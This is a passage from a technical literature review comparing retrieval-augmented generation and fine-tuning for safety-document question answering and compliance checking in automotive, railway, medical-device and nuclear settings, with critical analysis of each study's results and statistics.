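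Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, did compare them directly, using private documents from BMW. One set consists of car manuals in ordinary language. The other consists of tickets about vehicle defects, full of part numbers, error codes and abbreviations. Retrieval beat fine-tuning on both, and with retrieval, open models did about as well as GPT-4o on the manuals. Fine-tuning certainly changed the style of the answers. GPT-4o's answers about the manuals shrank from 166 tokens to 26 on average, close to the 15 of the reference answers. (GPT-4o also wrote the questions and marked the answers, which may have given it some advantage.)

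They also calculated what a correct answer costs once a person has to check it:

cost = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

A user checks each answer that a system generates and, if it is wrong, either tries again or does the work by hand. Sturm and colleagues set the cost of checking an answer at $0.10 and the cost of doing the work by hand at $1. If generating an answer costs $0.01 and the user tries again after half of the wrong answers, the average total cost per answer is about $0.17 for a system that is right 90% of the time and $0.85 for one that is right 20% of the time.

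The system saves money only if S × H is greater than G + V. At these prices, it has to be right at least about 11% of the time. An unadapted model fell short of that on the defect tickets, at $1.43 per answer. Safety review has a much higher threshold because checking is expensive. If checking an objection takes an assessor half as long as reviewing the point unaided, the model must be right more than half the time to save any work.

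### Training for the searches that fail

Retrieval moves much of the risk of error from the model to the search. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it. In *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to use good search results but rely on its own memory when the results are bad.

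The existing method, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), gives the model the right passage for some training questions and only distractors for others, and each question stays in the same group throughout training. Bhushan and colleagues suspected that the model would learn to rely on the prompt for some parts of a document and on memory for others. To test this, they trained a model that always saw the right passages for chapters 4 and 5 of a manual and never for chapters 1 to 3. The model did badly on chapters 4 and 5 when the search failed to find the right passage, and it made poor use of correct passages from chapters 1 to 3.

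To solve this, they generated about five differently worded answers to each question and paired them at random with good and bad search results. They also added general-purpose examples to the training data to keep the model from forgetting its other skills, and put a phrase naming the subject area before each question. They trained Mistral 7B with LoRA on two IBM technical manuals published after the model's release. The table shows the share of correct answers for the first manual, as judged by another language model. The average score on four general benchmarks was 56.4 before training, and the last column shows how much it changed.

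| Setup | All questions | Search failed | Search succeeded | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with retrieval | 79.3% | 56.4% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, no retrieval | 83.3% | 81.9% | 84.1% | −5.7 |
| RAFT | 84.0% | 78.4% | 87.6% | −5.4 |
| New method | 93.6% | 89.8% | 96.1% | −1.2 |

RAFT made the model worse at using a correct passage (its score fell from 94.1% to 87.6%), but the new method did not. Most of the new method's benefit came from the multiple answers. Without them, its overall score fell to 84.6%, much the same lesson as from the paraphrases in 2023.

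The training and test questions came from the same chapters, so this method is for a fixed collection of documents. It could suit a safety standard, which changes every few years. It suits a safety case much less well, since each case would need its own round of training before the review could start. A more basic objection is that when the search finds nothing, the trained model answers from memory. The assessor then has no passage to check and may not learn that the information is missing from the documents, which may be the finding that matters in a review.

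### A test that fine-tuning won

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, reached the opposite result with questions that require combining several facts. They wrote over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024 and tested three models with 7 billion weights each. Llama 2 scored 27.8% unaided, 32.9% after training on the raw articles, 67.2% with retrieval and 83.2% after training on questions with their answers. The four methods ranked in the same order for the other two models.

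Part of this gain probably reflects real knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each wrote two questions for every passage. DeepSeek's questions went into the training set and GPT-4's into the test set, so the trained model had already been trained on questions about the passages it was tested on. It had also been trained on the format, with an extra output layer that only picked one of the options, while the model with retrieval was given written instructions and three examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can mix learning facts with adapting to the answer format or finding shortcuts. They did not test a trained model with retrieval. Nor did they train one on questions about unrelated events, which would have shown how much of the gain came from format alone.

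The gap between 32.9% and 83.2% is still a good reason to keep domain text and labelled examples apart. It also points to a possible problem with models trained on past reviews, which may likewise learn what a typical verdict looks like.

### Longer prompts, repeated searches and stronger models

Many of these experiments used small models from 2023 or 2024 and a single search per question. Both limitations matter now.

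One alternative is to skip the search and put whole documents in the prompt. *Agri-Query* (2025) tested this with an agricultural machine's manual of 59,000 tokens, well within the limit of Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model was 88% accurate with combined keyword and embedding search, and significantly less accurate with the entire manual in the prompt. Newer models may well handle long prompts better, but *Generation-Augmented Generation* (January 2026) still listed overlooked and misread passages among the problems of long prompts. The documents may also not fit. At about 500 tokens a page, the roughly 10,000 pages behind the air traffic control case would come to 5 million tokens, about five times what Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts.

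For a single safety case, though, a long prompt is clearly attractive because it would contain both the pump's test report and its appendix. The model would only have to pick out the age of the batteries, and nobody would have to think of searching for it.

Repeated search should help most with questions like those of Yang and colleagues, where the first fact reveals what to look up next. Their system searched once and kept four passages, so its 67.2% probably underestimates what agentic RAG could do on such questions, though they did not test it.

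An agent that decides when to search must recognize when it needs to. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) points out that agents often fail at this when the model has just enough knowledge to give a confident wrong answer. For safety case review, requiring a search for every factual claim would be safer than leaving the decision to the model.

Stronger models have less to gain from fine-tuning on facts. They start with more factual knowledge, and in Soudani and colleagues' tests the larger models usually gained nothing from fine-tuning when they were given the right passage. Those models had at most 11 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the much larger models in use today. But nothing in the newer comparisons suggests that fine-tuning has become the better way to supply facts that a search can find.

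### Recall and sufficiency

In nearly all of these tests, the answer to each question is a fact stated in some passage. Ovadia and colleagues chose their exam subjects because the questions need little reasoning. A comparable question about the infusion pump would be how long before shutdown the alarm started. The answer, 12 minutes, is on page 3 of the test report. Whether 12 minutes is long enough is a different kind of question. A search can find recorded facts about staffing and noise on the ward, but the reviewer still has to decide whether they support the claim.

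Engineers have mostly not fine-tuned models to make such decisions. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 earlier engineering systems built on language models. Five used fine-tuning, three to generate scripts or simulation inputs and two to answer questions about documents. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned a model to choose a method of analysis from the description of a problem. This choice is a judgement, but a fixed criterion supplies the right answer for training. Labels for whether evidence is sufficient have to come from experts, who may disagree.

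The tests also give the model the question, but the hard part of the pump case is thinking to ask about the age of the batteries. *Agri-Query* comes a little closer with its questions that the manual could not answer, since the model had to recognise that something was missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for about 80% of them and answered the rest anyway, but each question still specified what to look for. A fairer test of a reviewer would provide the complete test report, including the appendix, ask only whether the evidence supports the claim, and count how often the model mentions the new batteries unprompted.

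## Retrieving safety documents in rail, medical and nuclear work

A few groups have built retrieval systems for the documents that safety engineers and assessors use, with general-purpose models and no fine-tuning. A railway system that checks compliance comes closest to reviewing safety cases. A framework for medical devices exists only as a design so far, and a nuclear laboratory has used retrieval to write part of a safety analysis.

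### Two searches in parallel for railway cybersecurity

*Multi-Stage Retrieval for Operational Technology Cybersecurity Compliance Using Large Language Models* (Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues, 2025) checks railway project documents against cybersecurity standards. The documents were a case study with an initial risk assessment, a set of security requirements and a first division of the system into security zones. The standards were IEC 62443, a series on industrial control systems, and IEC 63452, a railway standard that was then forthcoming. Most of the 44 test questions came from IEC 63452, and the correct answer to each was full, partial or no compliance.

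The baseline version searched only the project documents and gave the model the best two chunks, each about 1,000 tokens. The parallel version also searched the standards in the same way and added the best two chunks. Its prompt kept the two kinds of text under separate headings. The model had to take evidence only from the project documents and use the standards only to understand the question. It also had to reason step by step and then summarise how it had reached its answer.

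A cybersecurity expert judged the answers. (The published counts add up to 42, not 44.)

| Version | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect | Ranked strongest for reasoning | Ranked weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project documents only, GPT-4o | 19 | 17 | 6 | 2 | 26 |
| Standards added, GPT-4o | 27 | 9 | 6 | 26 | 4 |
| Standards added, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

Adding the standards mostly turned partially correct answers into correct ones. Many of the partial answers had been relevant but too general, and the standard presumably showed the model what a complete answer had to cover. With half a point for each partial answer, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.65 to 0.75. The reasoning results, which look more dramatic, come from the expert ranking the three answers to each question, so the baseline could have come last 26 times even if its reasoning was decent.

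The number of incorrect answers hardly changed. Bolton and colleagues conclude that the search over the project's documents is the bottleneck, because extra text from the standard cannot help if the search has missed the relevant passage. They infer this from the totals, which is weaker evidence than tracing each wrong answer to its cause, but the inference is reasonable.

They also had another model, Llama 3.1 405B, check for hallucinations (statements without support). It flagged one answer from the baseline, ten from GPT-4o with the standards and six from Claude 3.5 Haiku with the standards. Bolton and colleagues attribute the increase to the checker, which tended to flag answers that drew on the standard without citing it. That may not fully explain the increase, because the models sometimes confused the standard with the project's documents. The 2025 paper describes this confusion as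 rare, but in their later paper on a fine-tuned successor, Bolton and colleagues write that it happened often and that the model also invented justifications for irrelevant chunks that the search had ranked highly.

A model can confuse a standard with project evidence because the standard describes the documents that a compliant project should have. For example, a standard for infusion pumps might contain the clause "the manufacturer shall test the low-battery alarm with aged batteries". A search for evidence about old batteries would rank that clause very highly. If the model mistook it for project evidence, it would report that the manufacturer had done a test that the standard only requires. These errors nearly always favour the developer, which makes them worse than random errors.

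A simple program could catch many of them by requiring a verbatim quotation for every finding and rejecting any quotation that does not appear in the project's documents. It would not catch the irrelevant chunks, because quotations from those are genuine. A person has to read them to see that they are unrelated to the question.

The search problem is probably worse in practice than in this test. The case study was much smaller than a real set of compliance documents, and it referred to other documents that the researchers could only presume existed. The questions tended to be about sections that were present, so the right answer was rarely that the evidence was missing.

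Another railway project also suggests that search matters a great deal. Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, built a system that answers engineers' questions about European train-control specifications, one of which is 701 pages long. Five testers gave the top rating to 23% of the first release's answers and 39% of the second's, while the share with the lowest rating fell from 44% to 30%. Between releases, the developers changed the embedding model, the retriever and the prompt. They had fine-tuned the language model before the first release, so fine-tuning does not explain the improvement. They also saw more hallucinations when a question asked what an acronym meant and the search results were poor.

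### Tying medical findings to their sources

Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, propose a framework for medical devices in which the model produces "source-linked safety items" instead of free text. Each item has fixed fields for the model's statement, the reason for it, the source documents and their versions, and any assumptions. It also has flags for problems such as weak support, conflicting sources or missing evidence. An expert then accepts, rejects, edits, merges or splits the item and records why.

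In their main example, a software change alters how an infusion pump detects a blockage in the line and when it sounds the alarm. The system should retrieve the requirement for alarm timing, an earlier analysis of blockages, the test of alarm delay and a complaint about a slow alarm response. The model uses these to propose that a late alarm could let underinfusion continue. It records the assumption that staff rely on the alarm to notice a blockage, and flags the item as a possible duplicate. The reviewer merges the item with an existing one but notes that the software change has introduced a new cause.

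The record goes further than an ordinary page citation because it includes the version of each source. If the alarm requirement changes next year, the system can find every item that depends on the old version and send it back to an expert.

Nobody has yet shown that the framework works. Gangopadhyay and colleagues report no evaluation results, but they plan to compare prompting alone, retrieval, and the full framework on at least two devices. They would use unpublished or newly built cases so that the models cannot have seen them. Experts would first write their own analyses so that the researchers could count what the models miss. Yu and colleagues had no such analyses for comparison when they tested prompted review. The other planned measures include unsupported claims and the time experts spend on each item.

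They also surveyed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering. Retrieval was the main method in 15 of these papers and fine-tuning in three. Of the 14 papers about assurance cases and defeaters, two relied mainly on retrieval and none on fine-tuning.

Some studies in medical regulation report measured results, but for simpler tasks. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *Standard Applicability Judgment and Cross-jurisdictional Reasoning*, built a system that reads a description of a device and picks out the standards that apply to it. It searches over 3,900 Chinese and American entries and labels each candidate as mandatory, recommended or not applicable. A program compared the results for 105 devices with experts' labels. The top five results included at least one correct standard for 87% of the devices, compared with 18% when GPT-3.5 had to name standards from memory.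 The system got 71% of the labels right, compared with 14% for GPT-3.5. However, the paper describes a fallback routine that filled in labels from the answer key during evaluation, so the 71% may be too high.

The 87% is also a lenient measure, because a search counts as a success if it finds one correct standard, even if it misses others that apply. For the other 13% of devices, the model had no correct standard to choose from.

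*Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* (Proestel, Jeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the FDA in which GPT-4 Turbo answered 112 questions using a retrieval system loaded with 711 guidance documents, mostly about drug development. Three clinicians scored each answer separately and then agreed on a final score. About 70% of the answers were fully correct, 17% partially correct, and 13% wrong or irrelevant.

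The researchers then looked for the cause of each of the 15 bad answers. In eight cases, the search returned the wrong document or the wrong part of the right one. Three bad answers came from tables that the software failed to read properly, and three from poor or confusing wording by the model. Only one was a hallucination. This is more direct evidence for what Bolton and colleagues suspected about their railway system, although 15 answers is a small sample.

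Bad answers were also more common for questions that asked for a list (seven of 26) than for yes-or-no questions (one of 26). Reviewers often need lists, such as all the hazards without a test, and a list is only right if the search has found every item.

### Drafting a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) is a case study from the National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC), a US Department of Energy programme at Idaho National Laboratory. It used a model to write part of a safety document rather than review one. The model drafted the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis, describing the plant and outlining the safety case. The facility is a real test site for small reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat, but the gas-cooled reactor inside it was hypothetical.

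The team used a pre-release Microsoft tool in which several GPT-4o agents search for material, write the sections and check them. The tool retrieved design descriptions, engineering calculations, hazard evaluations and failure analyses. The team also connected it to NRIC's project database so it could look up design requirements.

In written comments, nuclear safety analysts said the chapter was incomplete but a useful starting point. They estimated that it would save about half the time needed to write the analysis by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues later call this saving "demonstrated", which is too strong because nobody timed the work with and without the tool.

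The analysts also found many defects. The chapter described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which are features of other kinds of reactor. It gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, 30 times the facility's limit. Sections meant as brief overviews went into too much detail, yet the chapter contained few of the design's actual numbers. It also contained leftover instructions and fragments of the agents' conversations with each other.

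The team generated one section, on the plant's major structures, with three tools, and this test produced the most worrying error. The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a given pressure. The Microsoft tool gave the limit as 10,500, a figure that appears in none of the sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both gave the correct limit. Claude averaged 5 out of 5 across four measures of quality, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5. A newer model therefore seems to fix many of these problems, though this was a single section and the tools differed in more than their models. GPT-5.2 still left out the reactor protection system.

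The team also changed the search settings one at a time. Chunks of 600 tokens produced the most technical detail, while chunks of 2,400 tokens led the model to repeat itself. A low relevance threshold filled the text with plausible features of nuclear plants in general, and the strictest threshold lost details such as the wind and snow loads. These are impressions from very few samples per setting, but they illustrate how a stricter search drops facts as well as keeping out material that the model may treat as fact.

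We can infer little about review from the estimated saving. An analyst who edits a draft goes through it line by line and has a good chance of spotting a wrong leak rate. People want automated review partly so that experts can read less, but experts who read less may miss an error or omission. A rough draft can also be valuable if editors keep only half of it, whereas a review that finds only half of the serious faults could give false confidence. NRIC hopes to let the Department of Energy's reviewers query its database directly, which would be much closer to review.

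### When the search finds nothing

Some of the numbers missing from the nuclear chapter, such as the shutdown margin, were not in the source documents because the engineers had not finalised them. Others were in tables and figures that the embedding model could not process. A reader would see the same gap in both cases.

The same ambiguity arises in review. Suppose a model is checking G2, the claim that the toy pump guards against underinfusion when its battery dies. It searches for "alarm tests with aged batteries" and gets four chunks about alarms, none of which mentions the batteries' age. There are several possible explanations:

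- The manufacturer never tested old batteries, so the reviewer has a strong defeater.
- The test report is in the collection, but it refers to "cells after 500 charge cycles" and ranked fifth when the system keeps four.
- The result is in a scanned table that the software could not read.
- The report exists, but nobody uploaded it.

If the model reports evidence as missing when the search failed to find it, the author wastes time and the assessor learns to ignore such findings. An assessor who assumes that the search failed will miss a real gap in the evidence.

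A failed search is rarely obvious, because similarity search returns the closest chunks however poor the match, unless the system has a minimum score. The model has to detect that four passages about alarms do not answer the question. The railway system tended to justify irrelevant chunks, which suggests that models cannot be relied on to do this.

How often would a "missing evidence" finding be wrong? Let p be the share of claims whose evidence is on file, and r the chance that the search finds evidence that is there. Suppose also that the model recognises every failed search. The chance that the evidence is on file even though the search did not find it is then

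p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

In the FDA test, the system cited the right document for 89% of the questions. If a search of a safety case found existing evidence at the same rate, a failed search would be a less reliable sign of missing evidence in a good case than in a poor one. In a good case with evidence on file for 90 of 100 claims, the search would miss the evidence for about 10 of those 90 and also find nothing for the 10 claims that lack it, so about half of the "missing evidence" findings would be false alarms. In a poor case with evidence for only 50 of 100 claims, about 10% of the findings would be false alarms.

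Searching again with different words should help. If the second search failed independently of the first, only about one of the 10 false alarms in the good case would remain. But failures often have a common cause. For example, if the software cannot read a table, the model will not find it however it phrases the query.

Checking the collection itself is more dependable. A program can list the files and tables from which it failed to extract text, and compare the documents the safety case cites with those in the database. If a cited test report is there, the model can read the whole report instead of relying on chunks. The finding should then state what the model searched and how, for example "no test with aged batteries in the three battery reports, read in full". An assessor can check that much faster than a bare "evidence missing". Gangopadhyay and colleagues' framework flags missing evidence,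 but the expert cannot tell from the flag alone whether the evidence is absent or the search failed.

In a report from an industry conference, RAPS (2026) says a panel on AI in medical-device assessments held that the manufacturer or authority using an AI system's output remains responsible for its accuracy.

### Searching for evidence against a claim

A reviewer also needs passages that count against a claim. The natural query to write is worded like the claim, which makes it a poor way to find such passages. For the fine-tuned successor to their railway system, Bolton and colleagues turned the standard's requirements into questions that begin "Does the user documentation contain". Such questions suit a compliance check, but they are worded to find supporting passages.

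In the pump case, a search for "the pump guards against underinfusion when the battery dies" will rank the requirement, the hazard analysis, the test summary and the user manual highly, because the manufacturer wrote them all in the same terms as the claim. Suppose a nurse has filed this complaint: "Found pump off at 3 a.m., patient in pain, nobody heard anything." It does not mention a battery, an alarm or underinfusion. An embedding model may still rate it as somewhat related to the claim, but the search returns only four passages, and dozens of others match the claim almost word for word.

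Embeddings capture the topic of a passage much better than whether it agrees with the query, so "the alarm did not sound before shutdown" may rank about as high as "the alarm sounded before shutdown". Rebutting evidence that uses the claim's own vocabulary therefore has a reasonable chance of being retrieved. Undercutting evidence is harder to retrieve because it often concerns something not mentioned in the claim. For example, a record showing that all the test batteries were new is about purchasing, not alarms.

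The reviewer also has to combine that record with the test result, since neither is a problem alone. *Grounded Answers from Multi-Passage Regulations* reports that retrieval from regulatory texts gets notably worse when the answer is spread over several passages. This case has the added difficulty that one of the passages seems to be about something else.

One remedy is to search for the failure instead of the claim, with queries such as "pump stopped without warning" or "alarm not heard". A model could write its defeaters first and then search for each one, which could turn speculative objections like those in Yu and colleagues' experiment into specific ones. The system could also reserve part of the prompt for complaints and incident reports, so that the manufacturer's own documents cannot fill all of it.

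Another approach is to follow links instead of matching wording. In Gangopadhyay and colleagues' pump example, the complaint about the slow alarm is linked to the alarm function, so the complaint can be retrieved when that function changes, regardless of its wording. In their planned evaluation, experts can also mark a source as contradicting an item. However, someone has to create the links, and a complaint whose cause is unknown may not have one.

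No one has tested how well any of these systems finds counter-evidence. Searching for failures would also bring in a lot of noise, because a widely used device will draw many complaints, most of which will have little to do with the claim under review.

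## Fine-tuning on top of retrieval: assessing railway software

Document Retrieval-Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT), which Bolton and colleagues released in May 2025, is the closest published test of retrieval and fine-tuning together on safety assessment, though it still checks compliance rather than reviewing arguments. Their earlier retrieval-only system sometimes mistook the standard for the project's own documents and made up justifications for irrelevant chunks. DRAFT keeps that system's search over two collections and fine-tunes GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model that reads the results, on examples of how to use them.

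### How RAFT trains a model to read search results

DRAFT adapts retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), the method that Bhushan and colleagues set out to improve. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) compares answering questions from retrieved documents to an open-book exam. Using retrieval alone is like taking the exam without studying, while fine-tuning only on questions and answers is like studying without ever practising with the book open.

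RAFT supplies that practice with training prompts that typically contain a question, one relevant document and four distractors. GPT-4 wrote the target answers, which contain step-by-step reasoning and quote the relevant document word for word between special markers. To imitate such an answer, the model has to find the right document among the five. Some prompts contain only distractors but keep the same target answer, which pushes the model to memorise it.

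Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with medical questions (PubMed), questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA), and three sets of programming tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Question set | Untrained, with retrieval | Trained without documents, no retrieval | Trained without documents, with retrieval | RAFT without written reasoning | RAFT |
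|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 58.8 | 59.7 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA | 0.0 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 25.6 | 35.3 |
| Hugging Face | 26.4 | 61.1 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 74.0 |
| Torch Hub | 8.6 | 84.9 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 43.1 | 86.6 | 60.3 | 83.2 | 86.9 |

Adding retrieval to the model fine-tuned without documents lowered its scores on four of the five sets, by 26 points on TensorFlow Hub. RAFT fixes this, but on two of the programming sets it does no better than a fine-tuned model without retrieval. Much of its lead elsewhere comes from the written reasoning. On Hugging Face, practice with documents raised the score from 42.6 to 59.1, and adding the reasoning raised it to 74.0. Comparisons with the untrained model also exaggerate the gain, because its low scores, according to Zhang and colleagues, come largely from answering in the wrong style.

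Training with only the relevant document in the prompt often gave worse results than training with distractors. The best number of distractors was three for one set and one for another, and the best share of prompts containing the relevant document ranged from 40% to 100%.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAFT on the documents they had trained on, whereas an assessor gets a new set with every project.

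### From "shall" statements to training prompts

Bolton and colleagues also had to change RAFT in other ways. RAFT uses one kind of document and usually takes each answer from a single passage, whereas a compliance check uses both project documents and a standard, may need several passages, and can have a yes or no answer.

They started with the "shall" statements in EN 50128, the railway software standard that preceded EN 50716, and turned each into a question about whether the project's documents contain the required evidence. With some additions from internal guidance, this gave 577 questions: 465 for training, 56 for validation and 56 for the test. About 15% referred to another clause or annex, so a program looked up that text and supplied it during matching.

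The documents came from 13 real software projects and ran to 9,220 pages. Bolton and colleagues kept one project of 1,055 pages for testing and another of 907 for validation, which left 11 projects and 7,258 pages for training. The test therefore used new questions about a project that was not in the training data. This is a much stricter test of fine-tuning than most tests of factual knowledge, whose questions often covered the training documents.

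Bolton and colleagues next took each chunk of the project documents and found a question to match it. Starting from the questions and searching for chunks would have limited the training set to chunks that the search could already find. For each chunk, a search picked 25 candidate questions, a reranker cut them to five, and GPT-4o chose the best match. They then put chunks with the same question into random groups of one to four, and added one to four chunks of the standard from an ordinary search. Distractors filled the remaining places, so that every prompt contained four project chunks and four chunks of the standard.

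If a clause requires developers to record every test result, the prompt might contain two relevant chunks from test reports, two distractors about staff training and version numbers, and four chunks of the standard. GPT-4o would write the target answer before the distractors were added. It was told to reason step by step, explain which project passages mattered, quote them exactly and summarise how it reached its answer. It could use the standard to plan its reasoning but not mention it directly, which addresses the earlier confusion between the standard and the project documents.

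Two details of this process could have introduced errors. The questions came from EN 50128, but the search ran over EN 50716, so a chunk of the standard retrieved as relevant may not match the clause the question was based on. Bolton and colleagues also do not say whether they kept projects separate when they grouped the chunks. If they did not, a prompt could combine one project's test plan with another's test report, and GPT-4o would assess them as if they came from the same project.

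### Errors in the machine-written answers

Human assessors checked about 10% of the training examples. They changed about 30% of the answers they checked and made major changes to about 5%. Bolton and colleagues considered these rates low enough to keep the unchecked answers as they were.

They report 3,422 training examples, so the assessors would have checked about 342, changed 103 and heavily changed 17. At the same rates, assessors would have changed about 920 of the 3,080 unchecked examples, 154 of them heavily. Because the sample is small, the true rate of major errors could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, or roughly 95 to 240 of the unchecked examples. These estimates assume that the assessors checked a random sample.

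The real numbers may be somewhat lower. Training ran for 685 steps of four examples each, or about 2,740 examples, which is 80% of 3,422, so 3,422 may be the size of the whole dataset, including the validation and test examples. If so, about 740 unchecked training answers needed some change and about 120 needed a major one.

These errors probably did little harm if they were scattered, since the model sees many good answers for each bad one. But if GPT-4o often accepted weak evidence, GPT-4o-mini would have learned to do the same. Bolton and colleagues do not describe the major changes, and a list of them would be more informative than the percentages. The 30% figure may also be an underestimate, because the assessors were editing fluent drafts, which makes it easy to let a doubtful judgement stand.

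The training and validation losses do not help to settle this, because they only measure resemblance to GPT-4o's answers, including their layout, their quotations from the prompt and any errors in them. The training loss fell from about 1.0 to 0.2 and levelled off after some 300 steps, and the validation loss did much the same, which Bolton and colleagues took as a sign of success.

### A gain of half a point

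A safety assessor scored both models' answers to the 56 test questions from 0 to 10 on how well they matched an ideal response. The assessor did not know which model had written which answer. The average rose from 6.50 for the untrained model to 6.98 for the fine-tuned one. Bolton and colleagues describe this as a 7% improvement, which is relative to the starting score. The gain totals 27 points over the whole test, so a four-point improvement in each of seven answers would be enough to produce it.

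Bolton and colleagues published only the averages, so the uncertainty has to be worked out from an assumed spread. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores on the same question. The standard error of the average gain is then

SE = s / √56

| Assumed s | Standard error | Gain plus or minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.27 | −0.05 to 1.01 |
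| 3 | 0.40 | −0.32 to 1.28 |

The range excludes zero only if s is below about 1.8, and a value of 2 is quite plausible. For example, s would be 2 if each model's scores had a standard deviation of 2 and the two sets had a correlation of 0.5. The gain may well be real, but a test of this size cannot distinguish a useful improvement from almost none.

These ranges reflect only the choice of questions. All 56 questions concerned the same project, one person did the scoring, and there was only one fine-tuned model. Bolton and colleagues also do not say who wrote the ideal responses. If those responses followed the same format as the training answers, the fine-tuned model had an advantage unrelated to its judgement.

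It is also unclear whether the untrained model received the full instructions that GPT-4o had for writing the training answers. A better prompt might have closed the gap. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) used RAFT to train small models on questions about Abu Dhabi's financial rulebooks. RAFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.668 to 0.725, and so did putting three worked examples in the prompt. However, the examples made two other models worse, while RAFT improved both.

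Bolton and colleagues published a journal version of DRAFT in *IEEE Access* in January 2026. Its abstract mentions no additional models or experiments, and it replaces the 7% figure with "an improvement in correctness".

### Better use of evidence, but more caution

Bolton and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model consistently ignored irrelevant documents, whereas the model without fine-tuning often discussed every chunk it was given. The fine-tuned model also recognised some evidence that the other had missed for lack of domain knowledge. Its answers were better organised and more convincing, especially on complex questions, but sometimes too long on simple ones. They also sounded more confident, which is an improvement only if they were correct more often.

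The model sometimes avoided making reasonable assumptions when the documentation was incomplete. Bolton and colleagues count this as a weakness, but an independent assessor might prefer it. In the infusion pump example, a model should not assume that the manufacturer tested old batteries.

They also doubt that fine-tuning is always worth the cost for organisations with access to the strongest models, which may already reason well enough. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini was already so good that it had little room to improve, but an average of 6.50 out of 10 doesn't fit that explanation very well. The search may have limited the scores instead. They had found it imperfect in their earlier system, and fine-tuning the language model cannot recover a passage that the search missed.

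Other research partly supports their doubt about fine-tuning. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared simple and elaborate ways of training models to cope with bad search results. Llama 2 7B averaged 41.1% on four sets of questions after training on randomly chosen search results, and 46.7% after a more elaborate method that penalises uneven performance across good and bad results. The newer Llama 3 8B scored 48.3% with random results and 46.9% with the elaborate method. However, it scored only 34.8% without training, so it still benefited from the simple kind. Some of that benefit probably came from learning the answer format, because the score required an exact match with the reference answer.

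### Separating the effects of the two methods

Both models in Bolton and colleagues' test used retrieval, so the result does not measure what retrieval contributes. Removing retrieval entirely would make little sense, since no model can judge a private document without seeing it. But the researchers could have removed the standard from the prompt, or given both models hand-picked passages to separate search errors from reasoning errors. They also did not train a version without distractors, so it is unclear whether the distractors helped.

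Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) make more of these comparisons in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*. They tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on 697 multiple-choice questions from 14 past US licensing exams for nuclear reactor operators, and tried two ways of splitting the reference handbooks into chunks.

| Training | No retrieval | Retrieval, fixed-length chunks | Retrieval, chunks that follow the handbook's sections |
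|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| Questions with worked answers | 75.6% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| RAFT | not applicable | 77.5% | 75.5% |

Fine-tuning alone added about 24 points, while retrieval alone added 10 to 13. Together they added 26 to 28, less than the sum of the two. The best combination reached the 80% pass mark on eight of the 14 papers, while the model without fine-tuning reached it on none, even with retrieval.

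This exam is unusually favourable to fine-tuning because the regulator took most of the questions from the bank that supplied the training set. Hwang and colleagues removed exact copies, but some reworded versions remained. There is no such bank of questions about the contents of a new railway project.

Including retrieved passages in the training prompts made the results about two points worse. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the worked answers using passages from one search, but Gemma saw passages from a different search during training. Hwang and colleagues suspect that this mismatch taught Gemma to assert facts that its prompt did not support, but they have not tested this. DRAFT avoids the mismatch because GPT-4o wrote each answer from chunks that were also in the training prompt.

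One of the 14 papers shows a risk for any fine-tuned assessor. The untrained model scored 3.7 points below its average for that type of reactor, but the fine-tuned model with fixed-length retrieval scored 11.3 points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the training set probably covered the paper's topics poorly, and they warn that a model in use would sound just as confident despite such a gap. A similar drop could occur on a railway project that uses technology absent from the 11 training projects, and testing on a single project is unlikely to reveal it.

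### Distractors that are too easy

Bolton and colleagues call their distractors "meaningful", but they describe sampling them from all the other chunks in the training documents. Those documents run to over 7,000 pages, so a random chunk will usually be about something obviously different. Real search errors are harder to spot. For example, a search for evidence about the current software might return a test report for the previous version, with the same headings and vocabulary.

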